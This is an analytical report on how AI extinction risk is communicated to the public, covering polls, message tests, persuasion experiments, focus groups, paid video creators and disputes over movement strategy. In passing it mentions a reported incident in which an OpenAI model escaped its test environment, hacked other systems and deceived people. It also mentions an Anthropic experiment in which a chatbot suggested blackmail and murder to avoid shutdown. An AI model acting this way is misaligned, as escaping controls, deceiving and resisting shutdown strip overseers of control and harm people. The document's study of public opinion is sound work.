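Other signers were known for work outside AI. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) mentions the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told the magazine that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one of these problems in time. Such names made it harder to dismiss the warning as the obsession of a few people in Berkeley, even though a constitutional lawyer has no special knowledge of whether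 engineers can control a superintelligence.

### Agreement, worry and salience

A person may agree that governments should watch for asteroids but never worry about them, leave them off a list of the country's problems and decline to sign a petition about them. Polls about AI show a similar pattern, so their results depend on whether the pollster asked about agreement, concern, salience (how high an issue ranks among others) or willingness to act.

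Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults online within days of the statement's release and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. However, 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, hardly changed from 71% in April.

The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports higher agreement, 70%, in a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters in July 2023. The institute commissioned the survey and announced it at its launch, when it said it would advocate policies to prevent catastrophe. The announcement gives two different figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The institute acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues.

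Agreement was lower elsewhere, ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea when the UK government tested the statement's wording in several countries.

People can agree with such a sentence in a poll without deciding which other priorities should get less money, or whether a company should have to delay a product. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agreed might not support the policies needed to treat AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear weapons.

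The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In various polls, though, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

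Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement and after the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Search data are a rough guide to public interest, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, since someone who has just read a front-page story about extinction may feel no need to look it up. The data suggest that the statement did not start a lasting rise in interest. They end in autumn 2025, a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread widely, so later events could still have caused such a rise.

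### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations tested which messages might lead people to act. They recruited 1,063 American adults through online panels and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

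The organisers used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. In the simplest form of scoring, a message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times scores (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or 0.2. If everyone chose at random, every message would score about zero.

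Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Older people responded most strongly to jobs and children, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

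Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could greatly affect a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better-worded message about extinction might also have performed better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

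MaxDiff also measures only relative preference. Suppose 31% of people would sign a petition after reading a message about jobs, and 30% would after reading one about extinction. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would lose every comparison, despite attracting almost as many signatures. The test didn't offer anyone a real petition. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom saw this as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

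Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did badly because reminders of death make people defensive, few people intuitively understand exponential growth, and nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover. They draw these ideas from research on other subjects and say they have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

One possible counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. The reply to this example is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

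They also point out that people in AI safety are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. If so, these people's experience is a poor guide to what will persuade everyone else. A group of people convinced by one argument may keep repeating it long after it has reached most of the people it could convince.

The remedy Trippenbach and colleagues propose, telling vivid stories of present harm, fits poorly with what the rationalists taught. They recommend such stories partly because of the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, and think the stories are useful "regardless of how common they may be". Kahneman and Tversky studied this habit as a source of error, and the rationalists tried to train themselves out of it. A campaigner could use a true story honestly, but would still need to say how often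 such things happen to help people judge the risk well.

### Arguments with and without replies

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more direct test of persuasion, which the research group AI Impacts ran for its own interest and calls "small and scrappy". In four polls, about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or serious disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate.

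In the first poll, the organisers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The main poll, with 500 people, left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. On the same assumption, a gap at least this large between the numbers raising and lowering their estimates would occur about 7% of the time.

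AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain the reversal. This is plausible, but the organisers did not randomise who saw them within a single poll. The Harvard audience's estimates rose even though it also heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them. A commenter suggested that AI Impacts put a reply under each counterargument to see whether the effect disappeared. Anyone who tests only one side of an argument will probably overestimate how well it will do in public, where opponents can reply.

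One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates of doom, but people rated it the third most compelling. This raises a doubt about the Seismic test, where participants chose messages by how compelling they were, because people can find a message compelling without changing their beliefs about the danger.

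The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter noticed that it gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction, while participants had started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%. Someone who has just said 24% has good reason to lower their estimate on learning that experts say 5%. The 5% figure, which led to alarming headlines in 2024, may therefore have reassured people in this test.

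In Noah Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of 100 participants reported becoming more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after spending about three minutes reading one of four texts. This appears to show much stronger persuasion, but Wilson asked people only afterwards whether the reading had affected their concern, and offered three answers for an increase and one for a decrease. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. AI Impacts asked for estimates before and after, and found that most people didn't change theirs.

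Wilson's four texts covered expert opinion, an AI that takes its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence and a story about gradually losing control. The story had the highest average, but with about 25 readers for each text, the differences were not statistically significant.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Gebru and Torres make the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. All were from the United States except 1,500 people in the second experiment, who were from the United Kingdom.

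Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk from AI, its present harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

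The table shows how extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
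| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would be likely to pass an ordinary 5% test by chance. The main sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

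Extinction headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they still rated as more likely than existential ones. This fits Seismic's finding that messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, though Seismic tested which messages might prompt action rather than what people believed.

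The experiments are much better evidence about individuals than about institutions. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a legislative committee that spends its only hearing on superintelligence has no time left to discuss discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open how extinction stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, which is a different experience from months of news coverage.

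### From present problems to a recent incident

If people care more about jobs than extinction, a campaigner might start with jobs and bring in extinction later. The research firm Engagious tried this in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

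Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message with four stages:

1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. A recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future dangers, from people using AI to cause catastrophes to AI threatening humanity by itself.
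4. Specific rules, such as government testing, incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

In July, the first version of the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the incident, which involved the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, and saw a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

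The difference is reasonable. If a listener thinks executives would exaggerate the power of their products whether or not the products were dangerous, the executives' warnings have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A break-in by an AI model is much more likely if such systems can escape their controls than if they can't. But it is weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, because models might often escape even in a world where people always regain control.

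Engagious changed other things between the rounds. For the August script, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying that AI was making people dumber. The firm's summary gives no sample size, dial scores or sponsor. The results are useful for choosing what to test next, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the incident.

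Participants in July also supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners who want testing and incident reports may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

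### The untested messenger

None of these studies gave people the same warning from different messengers, and there appears to be no published experiment on AI extinction that did. Engagious dropped the executives but also put a new story in their place. AI Impacts compared expert opinion with other arguments, so the arguments varied along with the authority behind them. Field gave AI experts texts by different authors, but the texts also differed in content.

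The most needed study of how to communicate AI risk would test whether the messenger affects how worried readers are. A researcher could write one short warning, randomly attribute it to Hinton, Yudkowsky, an Anthropic employee, a local nurse or nobody, and compare how worried readers were afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% of readers being worried, the researcher would need about 1,600 people for each version. Five versions would take about 8,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Varying what readers are told about the messenger would also help, because most people have never heard of the rationalists and a name alone may mean nothing to them.

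### Paying new messengers

Campaigners have started to recruit new messengers without waiting for such a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how AI safety groups pay or train online video creators. In 2025 and early 2026, all the videos on the British non-profit ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views combined. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

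The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society, such as automation or catastrophe. Seven of its dozen or so fellows were women, and most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. One of them, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and work to an audience that is about 70% women.

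Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the research group Palisade, told the fellows that nobody outside the field would understand terms such as "recursive self-improvement". He had learned to talk about extinction by chatting to strangers in bars and airports, where "I think we might all die" usually got their interest. That interest does not show that they would write to a politician, so his experience does not necessarily contradict the Seismic result.

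Views measure attention, and what attracts attention may mislead. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but choosing the most frightening part of a paper is selective reporting, and viewers may not know about the selection.

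Creators reach different audiences and use ordinary language, which eases part of the bottleneck. But they provide less independent evidence when the same community teaches them the arguments and pays for the videos. Hank Green, who made a sponsored post with ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Opponents have already attacked the funding. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology.

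### A broad coalition or a narrower cause

The message tests have sharpened a dispute over strategy. Some campaigners want to ally with people who are angry about jobs, children's safety, surveillance or data centres. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that the groups that organise will shape the law. He sees unaccountable billionaires as the common cause of the public's complaints and the fear of losing control of AI.

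*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to the subject, argues that the field leads with the message least likely to mobilise people and lacks the organised public it needs to keep regulations in place. The industry's money makes this argument more urgent. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports AI companies, had reported raising more than $75 million.

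The writer Anton Leicht opposes the plan. He writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that campaigners hope to make AI safety an issue many people care about and then organise those people to press politicians. He told Transformer that a movement trying to satisfy everyone could drop existential risk, the one concern it was meant to address. Campaigns to halt data centres or protect children online may attract many supporters without making the most dangerous systems any safer. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

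In a reply to a critic, Leicht explained that he objects to insiders creating a popular movement as a strategy, but not to people organising by themselves. Opponents could accuse the insiders of faking public support, he argued, and discredit the real campaigners too. Paid videos are open to this charge, and so is a campaign that talks about jobs while its donors mainly fear extinction, unless it is frank about its motives. John Sherman, who now runs an organisation that explains AI risk to the public, openly calls existential risk his primary concern and says campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination".

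Leicht's fear of losing the central concern is reasonable, but politicians who follow public opinion may ignore existential risk if campaigners raise it alone, since it came last in both Seismic's polling and its message test. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement devoted only to AI safety is a bad idea. They argue that action on present harms could lead to rules that also reduce larger dangers. For example, anger over chatbots and suicide might produce safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, though they concede that it might produce only age limits.

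The choice depends partly on what a campaigner wants. A law requiring companies to test models and report incidents could serve parents, workers and people who fear extinction, and participants in the Engagious groups supported such rules without sharing that fear. The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would require much larger sacrifices. Voters seem unlikely to accept those just to protect jobs or privacy, so supporters of a ban probably have to persuade people that extinction is a real risk.

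Whether the allies would stay together is also uncertain. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little to unite striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a proposed data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence. There are some signs of agreement, though. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge and for AI companies to be held accountable. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed it.

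A movement based on extinction risk alone had yet to attract many people. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a little over 1,000 people, fewer than work in AI safety, had committed to a march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book.
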